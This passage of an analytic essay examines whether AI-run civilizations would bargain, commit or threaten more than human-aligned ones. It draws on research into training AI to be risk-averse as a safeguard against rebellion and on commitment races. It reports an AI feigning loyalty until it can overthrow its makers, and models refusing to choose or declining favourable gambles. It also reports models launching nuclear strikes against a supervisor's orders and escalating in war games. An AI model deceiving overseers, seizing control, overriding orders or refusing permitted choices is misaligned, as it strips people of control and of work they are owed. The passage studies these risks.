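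We also learn little about which goals would come to rule a civilization by counting the possible ones. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) considers AIs that could threaten humanity without being confident of winning. Such an AI compares the expected benefits of cooperating and attacking, taking into account the chance that an attack fails. Lowering an attack's chance of success therefore also gives the AI less reason to attempt one. Shulman suggests building AIs whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and making credible commitments that reduce how much more they would gain from a successful attack than from cooperation.

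If takeover is risky and cautious AIs would accept what people offered them instead, the AIs that tried to seize everything would mostly be the ones willing to gamble. Misaligned civilizations would then tend to descend from risk-taking AIs. This selection effect would be weak if takeover was almost certain to succeed, or if people gradually handed over control without noticing. It may also apply to human rulers. Thornley and MacAskill think risk aversion is plausibly a large part of why people rarely try to take over the world. If so, a dictator who tried would probably be less cautious than most people.

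A second filter affects both kinds of civilization. An AI or a people with modest wants has little reason, except perhaps safety, to spread across millions of galaxies, so the civilizations that meet would disproportionately be those whose wants grow with their resources. The filter on takeovers somewhat supports the claim that misaligned civilizations are closer to risk-neutral, but the average difference could be small because the humans most interested in distant space are often close to risk-neutral too.

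### What a large civilization has to lose

A civilization with a million galaxies seems to have much to lose and little to gain from fighting for one more. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues similarly that, in a future with greatly expanded resources, some desires can be satisfied completely, so a very large share adds little value, and trying to grab one risks a conflict that could destroy much more. Whether this argument applies at a border between civilizations depends on what a war would put at risk.

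If a civilization could lose everything in a war, the first example applies, with 1 now standing for all that the two sides hold. A civilization with square-root utility would accept as little as a fifth of the total to avoid an even fight. But if the dispute is over a region only 1% as large as what the civilization already has, and the rest is safe, war is as good to it as a sure 0.3996 of the region, compared with 0.4 for a risk-neutral civilization. It is almost risk-neutral here because winning or losing 1% hardly changes how much it values another galaxy. A civilization with many separate borders can also expect its wins and losses to average out. Wealth can therefore make a civilization more willing to gamble if small wars stay small, but it has good reason to be careful if they tend to spread.

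A civilization that already has all it wants can only lose by attempting conquest. An AI that wants to protect its reward records is close to this position, since more resources are useful to it only for making the records safer. It has no reason to fight for territory, but it might attack if it thought that living beside an unfamiliar armed civilization was more dangerous than war.

Risk aversion favours peace only if peace is the less risky option. Thornley and MacAskill discuss two cases on Earth where it might not be. A risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might wipe out humanity to rule out an even worse fate. A risk-averse AI might also seize control to make the long-run future more predictable. They consider the second motive extremely weak, and calculate that paying the AI slightly more would outweigh it. This solution requires the AI to trust whoever pays it. Two civilizations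 would need a substitute for that trusted payer, such as a treaty that each could verify.

### The proposal to make AI risk-averse

Thornley and MacAskill want companies to train AI to be risk-averse as a safeguard in case it turns out misaligned. The AI would still have whatever goal training gave it, but people could pay it to cooperate. They recommend the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth, including the present value of its future pay. Utility approaches 1 as wealth grows but never reaches it, and a larger α makes it flatten out faster.

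Suppose an AI's utility from x dollars is 1 − e^(−αx), with α = 0.01 per dollar, and that rebelling gives it a 50% chance of a practically unlimited fortune and a 50% chance of nothing. Rebellion then has an expected utility of almost exactly 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise, an offer of x dollars has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x is about $394. If the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about ten cents a day. With α ten thousand times smaller, the AI is nearly risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000, but an offer of $3.94 million is still enough to keep it from rebelling.

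Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the AI is equally cautious about a given gamble however wealthy it is. Adding the same sum to every outcome multiplies every e^(−αw) by the same number, so the ranking of the options doesn't change. The square-root civilization became more willing to take risks at its borders as it grew, but an AI with this function would not.

Such an AI would pose very little danger to its neighbours when the outcome of a conflict was uncertain. With α = 0.01, it would prefer a sure $70 worth of resources to an even chance of a galaxy. It would also care more about whether an offer was credible than about its size. In Thornley and MacAskill's example, the AI would prefer its makers' offer of $394 to an outsider's offer of the whole universe if it thought the outsider was less likely to pay.

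The AI could also be very easy to exploit. Suppose a neighbour could start a war that had an even chance of taking everything the AI owned. The AI would give up all but about $70 worth of its holdings to avoid the war. With the much smaller α, it would insist on keeping about $693,000 worth, which is still a negligible amount compared with a galaxy. The proposal is meant for AI on Earth that is dealing with its makers, and a trait that makes an AI safe for them could be disastrous for a civilization that inherited it. The AI could protect itself if it could commit in advance to fight back.

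Risk aversion doesn't restrain an AI that is sure of winning. Deals that pay an AI to cooperate work only if it thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, and Thornley and MacAskill accept that extremely powerful AIs may be too confident of success to accept them. Goldstein leaves vastly stronger AI out of the bargaining model because it would lose almost nothing by going to war. A risk-averse neighbour is therefore most dangerous to a civilization much weaker than itself.

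Too much caution can also encourage petty theft. Thornley and MacAskill consider an AI choosing between cooperating, for a 51% chance of $394, and trying to steal $10, with a 99% chance of success. Their example AI cooperates, but a more cautious AI with α = 0.1 would try to steal the $10. Similarly, an overcautious civilization might never start a major war but still keep taking small border regions when it was almost certain to get away with it.

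Constant absolute risk aversion matters for interstellar bargaining only if it lasts. Thornley and MacAskill argue that a clever AI would have no reason to abandon it, even if it meant preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. The preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, so nobody can lead the AI through a series of trades, each of which it accepts, that leaves it with a sure loss. Many other kinds of risk aversion weaken when an agent faces the same choice many times, because over enough independent gambles the option with the higher average almost always comes out ahead. But an agent with constant absolute risk aversion that rejects a gamble once will also reject any number of independent repetitions. The same holds if many copies of the agent face the choice at once.

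This shows that the preferences are consistent, so an AI has one less reason to abandon them. It might still lose its caution if training never gave it those preferences. Thornley and MacAskill point out that an AI can't rationally be risk-averse in resources if it values paperclips linearly and knows that resources turn into paperclips at a constant rate. Training for risk aversion must therefore change its goal, its beliefs or its rationality. They conjecture that the goal would change, because false beliefs and irrational choices would hurt the AI's performance elsewhere in training. If training gave it false beliefs instead, a civilization would have plenty of time to correct them before it met another civilization.

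### What training has achieved so far

People can only afford to train AI on small gambles, while the choice between rebellion and cooperation has enormous stakes. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution learned on small gambles carries over to large ones. They trained their main model, Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B, on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and then asked it about prizes many orders of magnitude larger. In the tests, "Cooperate" offers a better chance of a modest prize, and "Rebel" offers a worse chance of a much larger one.

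Before training, the model chose to cooperate rather than gamble in about 2% of the cases with astronomical stakes. After training on worked examples of risk-averse answers, this rose to about 70%, with or without added questions that had tied options. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%, and activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs, raised it to 39%. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in models from Google and Meta, but concluded that the method isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. All of these results come from hypothetical questions.

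Another approach is to describe the kind of agent the AI should be and let it work out how such an agent would act. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 short "constitutions" with first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". A copy of the model with a constitution in its instructions acted as a teacher, and the researchers trained the model to respond as the teacher did, but without the constitution in its own instructions. They trained two Qwen and two Gemma models on open-ended situations that left out the menus of numbered odds used in the usual test.

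They then changed the form of the test, for example by making the decision part of a longer piece of work or by giving the odds in words like "likely". Averaged over four such formats, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the desired choice 90% and 95% of the time, while versions trained directly on the original test made it between 46% and 57% of the time. On the Gemma models, the directly trained versions did as well or better, so the advantage of character training depends on the model.

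Character training also had side effects. The larger Gemma model turned down favourable gambles on every question that tested for overcaution. All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. This would be a disadvantage for a civilization that wanted lasting peace, since impatient parties have less reason to keep promises. Dhoot and colleagues found only modest or inconsistent changes in power-seeking and almost no change in general ability.

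### How current models treat risk

These results come from models that researchers deliberately trained to be cautious. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, measured how models behave without such training. They offered each model a choice between a guaranteed sum and a 50-50 gamble, and varied the guaranteed sum to find where the model switched. In one experiment, the gambles paid either half or one and a half times their average value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million.

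Four models from leading companies became more cautious as the stakes rose. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of a gamble's average value for certainty at $10 and about 15% at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 went from about 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from zero to about 8%. For comparison, an agent with square-root utility over the prize would give up 6.7% at every scale. Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. Qwen3-8B's near-neutrality fits the low rate of cooperation that Zhang and colleagues found in the untrained version of that model.

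Newer models tend to be closer to risk-neutral. GPT-4.1 valued an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The average payout is 10 tokens, but 9.49 counts as risk-neutral because the test used whole-token steps. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models more often calculate the average, since models were also closer to risk-neutral when the format made that calculation easy. Claude Opus 5 was an exception among the newest models, and Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose. More capable AI is therefore not necessarily risk-neutral, although several leading models are close to it when the stakes are low.

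It's unclear why the four models grew more cautious at high stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may be imitating people, who also tend to be more careful with larger sums, or that safety training may have taught them to be more careful when more depends on a decision. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) starts from a hypothesis like the first, that models pick up something like human risk preferences from human writing and feedback. It separates a model's beliefs about a situation from its decisions, since a model that seems cautious may just expect bad outcomes. If the hypothesis is right, a misaligned AI that grew out of such a model might keep some human caution even if it lost most other human values. But $10 million is tiny compared with the value of a galaxy, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not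 predict what a model does when it acts on its own.

One of their experiments comes close to comparing the two kinds of civilization. They asked nine models to choose between a gamble and a sure amount for themselves, for another AI or for a person. Five chose differently depending on who would benefit, and each of those was at least as cautious for a person as for itself or another AI. On gambles worth ten tokens on average, Kimi K3 accepted a sure amount 1.82 tokens lower for a person than for itself, and Claude Opus 5 accepted one 1.10 tokens lower. An AI that bargains for humans might therefore take fewer risks than it would for its own ends, and accept a somewhat smaller share as a result. The tokens were imaginary, though, and the other four models, including GPT-5.6, showed no meaningful difference.

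## The ability to make binding commitments

The ability to make binding commitments could make a civilization either more or less prone to conflict. A cautious civilization can protect itself from extortion by committing in advance to fight back, and two civilizations can settle a dispute by lottery if both commit to accepting the result. But two civilizations can also commit to demands that add up to more than what they are dividing.

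### How an AI civilization could bind itself

People mostly rely on courts and reputations to make promises credible. Two civilizations have no court above them, and a record of honesty in small matters proves little when one side might be able to wipe out the other. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020) surveys what AI systems might use instead.

An AI could make its commitments credible by letting others read its source code. If its goals and decision rules have a compact form, a neighbour can work out what it will do, and two such AIs could even merge their goals into one. But current training methods produce huge, tangled networks. The survey points out that researchers have a map of all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and still understand little of how they work together. The comparison is a little unfair, because the map shows which neurons connect but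 not how strongly, while an AI could hand over its complete network. Advanced AIs might also redesign themselves to be easier to read, since this would help them make deals. A neighbour would still have to worry about what the AI did before the redesign, such as hiding a fleet and then erasing its own memory of it.

A neighbour can test a copy of the AI without understanding how the copy works. It can put the copy through simulated situations, including some where the copy would gain from betrayal, and watch what it does. The test is useless if the copy can tell a simulation from reality, or if it isn't a true copy.

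Building a joint successor to carry out the treaty, which Clifton and colleagues call a "value handshake", avoids some of these problems. Both sides can watch every step of the construction, so neither has to know what the other is thinking. But the successor's power to enforce the treaty depends on what the two sides hand over to it, so each would have to check that the other hadn't kept back some of its forces.

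Very simple machines are the easiest to verify. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union apparently built a system that could launch a nuclear counterattack based on sensor readings, with little human involvement. But simple machines can't carry out a complicated treaty, and they can misfire. Unforeseen details such as unusual weather have brought nuclear forces close to launching by mistake.

Simple machines work well for making threats, but according to the survey, most other commitment methods favour peaceful promises because these methods need the other side's help. A neighbour has good reason to put effort into verifying a treaty that benefits it, but very little reason to help an extortionist prove that a threat is serious.

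### What conditional promises can achieve

Promises become much more powerful when they can depend on what the other side has promised. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything. Each player does better by fighting, whatever the other does, so both fight and get 4 between them instead of the 10 they could have had. They could toss a coin for the 10, giving each 5 on average, but the loser would then do better by fighting.

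Kalai and colleagues let each player act through a device that can respond to the other player's device, but not to the action that device takes. This rules out impossible promises, such as two shops each promising to undercut the other's price by $50. Each device contains a plan, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two plans are identical, the devices add their numbers and use the part of the sum after the decimal point as a lottery draw. A result below 0.5 might mean that the first player gets the 10. Neither player can rig the draw, because the result is uniformly random as long as at least one of the numbers is. If the plans differ, each device punishes the other player with its fallback action, which limits that player to the most it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff, 2 in this example.

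A player who abandons the plan therefore gets no more than 2 on average, so any plan that gives both players at least 2 is stable. The same construction proves the general theorem for every feasible outcome, efficient or not, that gives each side at least as much as it could guarantee itself.

The proof assumes two players with a finite number of options, though it extends to more players if those who punish can coordinate. The players must know each other's options and payoffs. Their devices must be able to identify each other with certainty, and players must be unable to override their own devices later. Conditional promises achieve less if the players have secrets. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) shows that the outcomes must then also be incentive-compatible, meaning that no player can gain by acting as if its secret were different. Conditional disclosure, which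 DiGiovanni and Clifton proposed, partly removes this limit by letting devices reveal secrets safely.

The theorem also allows many outcomes. In the example, the players could agree on 5 each, on 8 and 2, or on 2 and 8, and fighting for 2 each is still an equilibrium. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an office with a large stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and the seller sign the same one. They think some informal talk would usually be enough to settle on a contract, which is plausible for people buying a house. But two civilizations that prefer different contracts would have to bargain over which one to sign, and they could fail to agree on that just as they could fail to agree on how to divide the territory.

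### When both sides hold firm

Commitment can also create conflict where there would otherwise be none. Suppose two civilizations dispute a region worth 1. Before they meet, each either commits to getting 0.7 or stays flexible and will settle for 0.3 if it has to. Two flexible sides get 0.5 each. A committed side gets 0.7 from a flexible one. Two committed sides fight and end up with 0.1 each.

If the other side is firm with probability f, being firm is worth 0.7 − 0.6f and being flexible is worth 0.5 − 0.2f. The two are equal when f is 0.5. In two peaceful equilibria, one side is always firm and the other always flexible, but strangers can't easily tell who should play which part. In the equilibrium where both sides follow the same strategy, each is firm half the time, they clash 25% of the time, and each gets 0.40 on average. If neither could commit, each would get 0.5.

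The table shows how the symmetric equilibrium changes as clashes become less destructive and the payoff from a clash therefore rises.

| Each side's payoff from a clash | How often each side is firm | How often they clash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 16% | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 25% | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 67% | 44% | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |

If each side gets 0.2 from a clash instead of 0.1, both take more risks and end up worse off on average. Making a clash less damaging helps only once both sides are always firm. If a clash does no damage, each side gets 0.5, the same as without commitments. Safe Pareto improvements aim to reduce the damage without giving either side a reason to demand more.

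More reliable commitments can do harm in a similar way. Suppose that the payoff from a clash is again 0.1, but an attempt to commit succeeds only with probability q and otherwise leaves the side flexible. When q is at most 0.5, both sides always try to commit, so they clash with probability q², which is 1% when q is 0.1, 9% when it is 0.3 and 25% when it is 0.5. When q is above 0.5, the rate stays at 25% because each side tries to commit less often. A civilization that gets somewhat better at making binding commitments may therefore get into more conflicts, even though commitments that are both perfectly reliable and conditional could prevent them all.

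These clashes happen because each side commits without seeing what the other has committed to. Clifton and colleagues suggest adding a fallback under which the sides bargain again if their commitments turn out to be incompatible, and then again if that fails. Both sides would need to have included this fallback before they met.

Commitments also do less damage if the parties can break them by accepting a penalty. Dutta (2024), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models this case and finds that bargainers agree immediately if they are familiar with each other. Civilizations from different galaxies would not have this familiarity at first.

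People do better in the laboratory than the theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of participants divide 12 euros. One proposed a split, and if the other rejected it, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could commit beforehand to a minimum share. A selfish responder should demand 10 euros, since the proposer would still get 2, but most demanded about half. When both could commit at the same time, they stayed even closer to half. In later rounds, pairs in both versions wasted almost no money, while pairs who could not commit still lost some through rejected offers. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the pattern.

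An even split is an obvious choice for people dividing 12 euros, but what counts as even is less obvious when two civilizations differ in size, arrived at different times and want different things from the same region.

### Commitment races

In the demand game, both sides choose at the same moment. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) explains why they might also rush to commit before thinking it through. An agent that chooses purely by the expected consequences of its actions will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to credible threats itself, unless it is worried enough about its reputation. In Chicken, for example, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash.

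An agent is effectively first if it commits before learning of its rival's commitment, largely regardless of when each commitment was made. It then leaves its rival to adapt, whereas if it had learned of the rival's commitment beforehand, it would have adapted itself. Learning about a rival can therefore be a disadvantage. Even thinking carefully about what the rival is likely to do might reveal something that weakens an agent's resolve, so the agent has a reason to commit while it still knows very little.

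Distance makes civilizations more likely to commit before they know what others have done. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda describes two AIs that each lock in an excessive demand because of the delay in verifying what the other has done. For civilizations ten million light-years apart, that delay is at least ten million years. A civilization that wants the advantage of committing first might bind its probes before launch, when it has never seen a neighbour.

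Kokotajlo gives an example of how binding commitments could go wrong even for agents that only want to defend themselves. Two AIs each commit to punishing bullies severely. One considers it bullying to demand more than Nash's bargaining solution allows. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, these commitments lock them into all-out war.

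The two standards can be very close. In the earlier example of a cautious A and a risk-neutral B, Nash's solution gave A about 38.5% of the region, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 38.7%. If A will fight for the higher figure and B will fight to hold A to the lower one, they destroy 20% of the region over a difference of less than 0.2% of it.

A more flexible policy could avoid most of this loss. Clifton and colleagues mention the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that agents with different standards of fairness resist excessive demands just often enough to remove the incentive to make them. B could accept A's demand 99.2% of the time and fight the other 0.8%. A would then gain nothing by asking for more than B considers fair, and the two would rarely fight.

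Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. One reply is that people are bad at binding themselves, whereas an AI could make a lifelong vow by changing its code. AIs might also be harder to retaliate against, and people fight more where nobody enforces the law. Others object that an AI that rushed into a terrible commitment would be too foolish to be dangerous. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but doesn't count on it, because the pressure to commit early applies before an AI has had much time to think.

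It is unclear how serious the problem would be for very advanced AI. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligence could resist this pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thinks the solution might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster, which would be enough in a case like the one above.

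### What updatelessness does and does not solve

Some researchers have hoped that advanced AIs would avoid these problems by being updateless. An updateless agent follows whatever policy looked best from its original beliefs, even if it later learns that the policy turned out badly in its case. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and will pay you $1,000 on tails, but only if they predict that you would pay them $100 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. If the coin lands heads, an updateless agent pays the $100, while most agents would rather keep it.

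Such an agent could keep agreements without outside enforcement. Suppose it had good reason to settle a disputed region by lottery, and its neighbour could predict whether it would honour a loss and would refuse the lottery if not. The agent would then honour the result even if it lost. It could also resist a bully who expected it to back down.

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) show what can go wrong when the original beliefs leave something out. Their agent, Alice, plays Chicken against an opponent who can predict her policy. She gets 0 if only the opponent swerves, −1 if only she does and −10 if they crash. If she is certain to drive straight on, a normal opponent predicts this and swerves. But with probability p, the opponent is "crazy" and never swerves. Always driving on therefore gives her −10p on average, so she should give way to an opponent who drives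 straight at her if p is above 10%.

Now suppose Alice has never considered that her opponent might be crazy. She commits to driving on, then sees her opponent do the same. If she sticks to her policy, she may crash into a crazy opponent. But if she would revise it, a normal opponent who predicts this will drive straight at her to make her think of crazy opponents and swerve. Macé and colleagues prove that no way of revising commitments can always be both optimal according to the agent's improved understanding and safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer to let the agent revise and accept that others will sometimes exploit it.

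This matters a lot for civilizations that lock in a policy early. A newly built AI may know nothing about how alien minds bargain, and it can't list in advance every discovery that should make it reconsider. Being updateless also doesn't determine which split two agents should choose. If each starts out believing that the other will probably yield, both may commit to driving on and crash, even though each follows its policy perfectly.

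### Which kind of civilization commits better

A misaligned civilization may find it easier than a human-aligned one to make credible promises. If one AI with a fixed goal runs it, no election or coup will change its policy, and it can bind itself as soon as it sees an advantage. A human-aligned civilization may want to keep people involved in important decisions, revise its values as it learns more and leave room for factions that disagree. Each of these gives its neighbours a reason to doubt that it will keep its promises.

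Suppose a treaty with humans is worth 0.5 to a neighbouring civilization if the humans keep it and 0.2 if they break it, while war now is worth 0.4. The neighbour will sign only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the humans will keep the treaty. Even if each new government has only a 0.1% chance of repudiating it, the chance that it survives a thousand governments is about 37%, which is below that threshold. Two civilizations might share a border millions of times longer than any human institution has lasted.

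Rival factions can make agreements harder to reach. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models a group whose members can each declare beforehand that they will reject any deal that gives them less than some minimum. If a deal needs everyone's consent, there is always an equilibrium in which the group loses some of the possible gains. If a deal needs only a majority, even a large one, every equilibrium is efficient. A human-aligned civilization that gave every faction a veto over treaties could therefore be a difficult partner even if every faction wanted peace, but it could solve much of the problem by changing its voting rules. A misaligned civilization of many rival AIs would face the same choice.

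A civilization that can't bind itself is also less likely to commit to something disastrous. In the demand game, if nobody believes the human-aligned side's commitments, that side will always be flexible, its neighbour will always be firm, and they will never clash. The human-aligned side gets only 0.3, compared with an average of 0.40 if both sides could commit. But because nothing is lost to conflict, the two sides together get 1 instead of 0.8. People who care only about their own civilization's share should want the ability to commit in this case, while those who think the neighbour would use its share almost as well should prefer not to have it.

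Keeping people involved can also give a civilization time to reconsider. A misaligned AI might bind itself within seconds of discovering the logic of commitment races, but a parliament would probably take longer and hear objections. This protection depends on the people involved, since a ruler who wants to look tough might order an obedient AI to make a demand that the AI would have advised against. Kokotajlo worries that "we'd wish we built a paperclip maximizer instead" if an AI with good values ended up in fights with many other value systems.

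A strong objection to the claim that human-aligned civilizations would be worse at making binding commitments is that they might have hundreds of millions of years to learn how before they met another civilization. A democracy that can't bind its future voters could still help build a successor that enforces a treaty, and give it control of the border. People could no longer change their minds about that treaty, but they could keep revising their values in everything else. Their AI could do all the technical work as well as a misaligned one could, and people would have a strong incentive to let it if a neighbour insisted on reliable promises.

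A misaligned AI might also have trouble proving it was trustworthy. According to the 2020 survey, judgments about an opaque AI's honesty would probably rely partly on its origins and history. An AI that had pretended to serve its makers until it could overthrow them should worry any potential partner. A civilization that had kept its internal agreements for a very long time could point to them as evidence of its honesty. Neither could easily prove its history to strangers, though light that left their homes long ago might provide some independent evidence.

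The difference in ability therefore seems likely to shrink with time. A commitment that either civilization made early, before it knew how to commit well, could last much longer. A misaligned AI that had just seized power and still had rivals might be under more pressure to make such commitments than a secure government, but a human-aligned AI developed in an arms race between states could be under just as much.

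### Conflicts that the overseers would reject

An intent-aligned AI can still misjudge a neighbour, so Clifton and colleagues ask whether intent alignment is enough to prevent "unendorsed" conflict, or conflict that the AI's overseers would, on reflection, have rejected when they deployed the AI. They use a fault tree to argue that it isn't. Engineers use these diagrams to trace an accident back to the combination of faults that caused it.

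An intent-aligned AI would enter such a conflict only if it made a mistake and consulting its overseers failed to correct it. The mistake could come from a lack of skill in bargaining. An AI might be brilliant at engineering but naive about incompatible commitments, because little in its training depended on them. It might also misunderstand what its overseers want. They may have views about how bad a particular war would be and about how they would like to think through a difficult negotiation, and the latter are harder to infer from their behaviour. An AI that learns from people's choices could copy an aggressive bias that those people would disown if they noticed it.

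An AI that is trying to do what its overseers want should check with them before it does anything irreversible. This is a good reason to expect fewer such conflicts, but the safeguard can fail in several ways. A crisis may leave no time to ask. An AI at the edge of a large civilization might have to wait millions of years for an answer from home. The overseers may not understand the question, or may themselves want to rush. They may also have forbidden the right choice long ago. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who prohibit their AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, a decoy that draws threats away from what it cares about. The developers could have prevented this with an exception for cases in which nobody is left to ask.

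If the two failures were independent, unendorsed conflict would be fairly rare because it requires both. For example, if the chance of a serious mistake were 10% and the chance that consultation missed it were 20%, the combined chance would be 2%. But the same pressures can cause both failures. A race to commit gives the AI less time to think and its overseers less time to check its work.

One response is to leave the problem to the AIs. If people build intent-aligned AI, it could study bargaining much faster than they can and warn them about bad commitments. This would help with any decision that can wait. It wouldn't help if people or early AIs had already locked in a harmful policy, or if they used the AI's advice only to win a race. Clifton and colleagues recommend preparing instructions for overseers on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage, so that the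 first intent-aligned AIs start out with good bargaining habits.

A misaligned AI can also make bargaining mistakes that it would regret by its own standards, and it has no overseers to catch them. But it isn't trying to follow overseers' wishes, so misunderstanding them wouldn't matter to it. Intent alignment therefore adds both a possible source of error and a check on errors. How useful the check is depends largely on whether the overseers understand bargaining better than the AI does, or at least have more time to think.

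## Making threats and being threatened

A civilization that can commit to fighting back can also commit to attacking a neighbour that refuses its demands. A threat is a promise to harm someone unless they make a concession, even though carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. Suppose A threatens to burn a thousand of B's star systems unless B hands over a border region. A gains nothing from the burning itself, which would use up fuel and machines, so it would leave the stars alone if the threat could not influence B's choice.

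Deterrence uses the same kind of promise to protect what one already has, as when A says it will burn the star systems if B invades. Refusing to trade involves no such promise. If A won't sell B a technology at the price B offers, B is no worse off than if they had never met.

These distinctions depend on who already had a right to what. If A and B both claim an empty region, B settles it, and A says it will attack the settlers unless they leave, A will call this defence and B will call it extortion.

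### When a threat pays

Suppose A wants a concession worth 0.1 and would lose 0.02 by carrying out its threat if B refused. If B gives in with probability p, A gets 0.1p − 0.02(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above 0.02/0.12, or one in six. In general, A gains on average from making a threat if p is greater than c/(g + c), where g is the value of the concession and c is the loss from carrying out the threat. When c is very small, the threat rarely needs to succeed. If c were only 0.001 in this example, one success in a hundred would be enough.

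A has nothing to gain from threatening a target that it knows will never give in. B may find it hard to become such a target if it decides each case as it comes, because A can predict that B will concede 0.1 to avoid a loss of 0.3. B does better if it commits in advance to never giving in and lets A verify the commitment. Even then, A might attack to impress its other neighbours, or because it committed to carrying out its threats before it learned what B was like.

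Threats do the most damage when A can't tell which targets will give in. The table shows what happens if A meets many civilizations that look alike, only some of which would give in.

| Targets that give in | A's average gain from a threat | Does A threaten? | Encounters that end in an executed threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.088 | Yes | 10% |
| 50% | 0.040 | Yes | 50% |
| 20% | 0.004 | Yes | 80% |
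| 15% | −0.002 | No | 0% |

As more targets learn to refuse, A carries out more of its threats, until so few targets give in that A stops making threats. A general shift towards refusing threats could therefore do a lot of harm before it does any good. A civilization that refuses threats can escape this harm only by proving that it will refuse.

Retaliation also discourages threats. If B can make A lose another 0.05 whenever A carries one out, A's threats must succeed about 41% of the time, instead of 17%, for threatening to be worthwhile. But any threats that A still carries out then cause more destruction.

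### Who would threaten more

Moral restraint makes carrying out a threat worse for the civilization that made it. If a civilization would regret carrying out a threat as much as losing 0.1, its total loss in the example is 0.12, and the threat must succeed about 55% of the time to be worth making. Its neighbours may also doubt that it would go through with the threat, which makes them less likely to give in. A human-aligned civilization with humane values should therefore make fewer threats than an AI that cares only about paperclips.

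The history of nuclear weapons makes this less reassuring. Democracies whose citizens mostly abhor killing civilians have kept nuclear arsenals for decades and threatened to use them in ways that would kill millions. Most of those citizens would call this deterrence, so it is better evidence that humane people will threaten terrible things to protect themselves than that they will do so for profit. But the line between protection and profit is easy to blur. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites warnings from scholars and expert bodies that nuclear threats are becoming a recurring tool of coercion. A human-aligned civilization under a cruel ruler might also have no scruples about making such threats.

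A misaligned AI with a simple goal, such as maximizing paperclips, makes threats only when it expects to gain from them. It will often expect to gain when targets are likely to give in or their resolve is hard to judge, but it will leave alone a civilization that can prove it won't give in. A human government might threaten that civilization anyway, out of anger or to look strong at home. The AI is therefore probably a worse neighbour than humans for civilizations that can't prove their resolve, and possibly a better one for those that can. An AI with a distorted copy of human values could be bad for both kinds of civilization if it kept human pride but not human scruples.

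### Language models in simulated crises

Nearly all the evidence on how present-day AI handles threats comes from language models in imaginary crises. Jensen and colleagues summarize the early experiments. Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran war games between invented nations and found that most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) simulated a crisis between the United States and China and found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 later models, in which models launched nuclear strikes even against a supervisor's orders.

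Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. They then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The roughly 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither model saw the other's choice until both had moved. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

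At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Threats rarely worked. After 268 nuclear-level actions, which included signals as well as strikes, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time, and only 18% of the time when the action was at least as severe as tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something, even when it was losing. In the earlier example, an 18% success rate would be just enough to make threats worthwhile. But an opponent who de-escalates hasn't necessarily given the threatener what it wanted, and the harm from nuclear war is far greater than a fifth of the value of most prizes.

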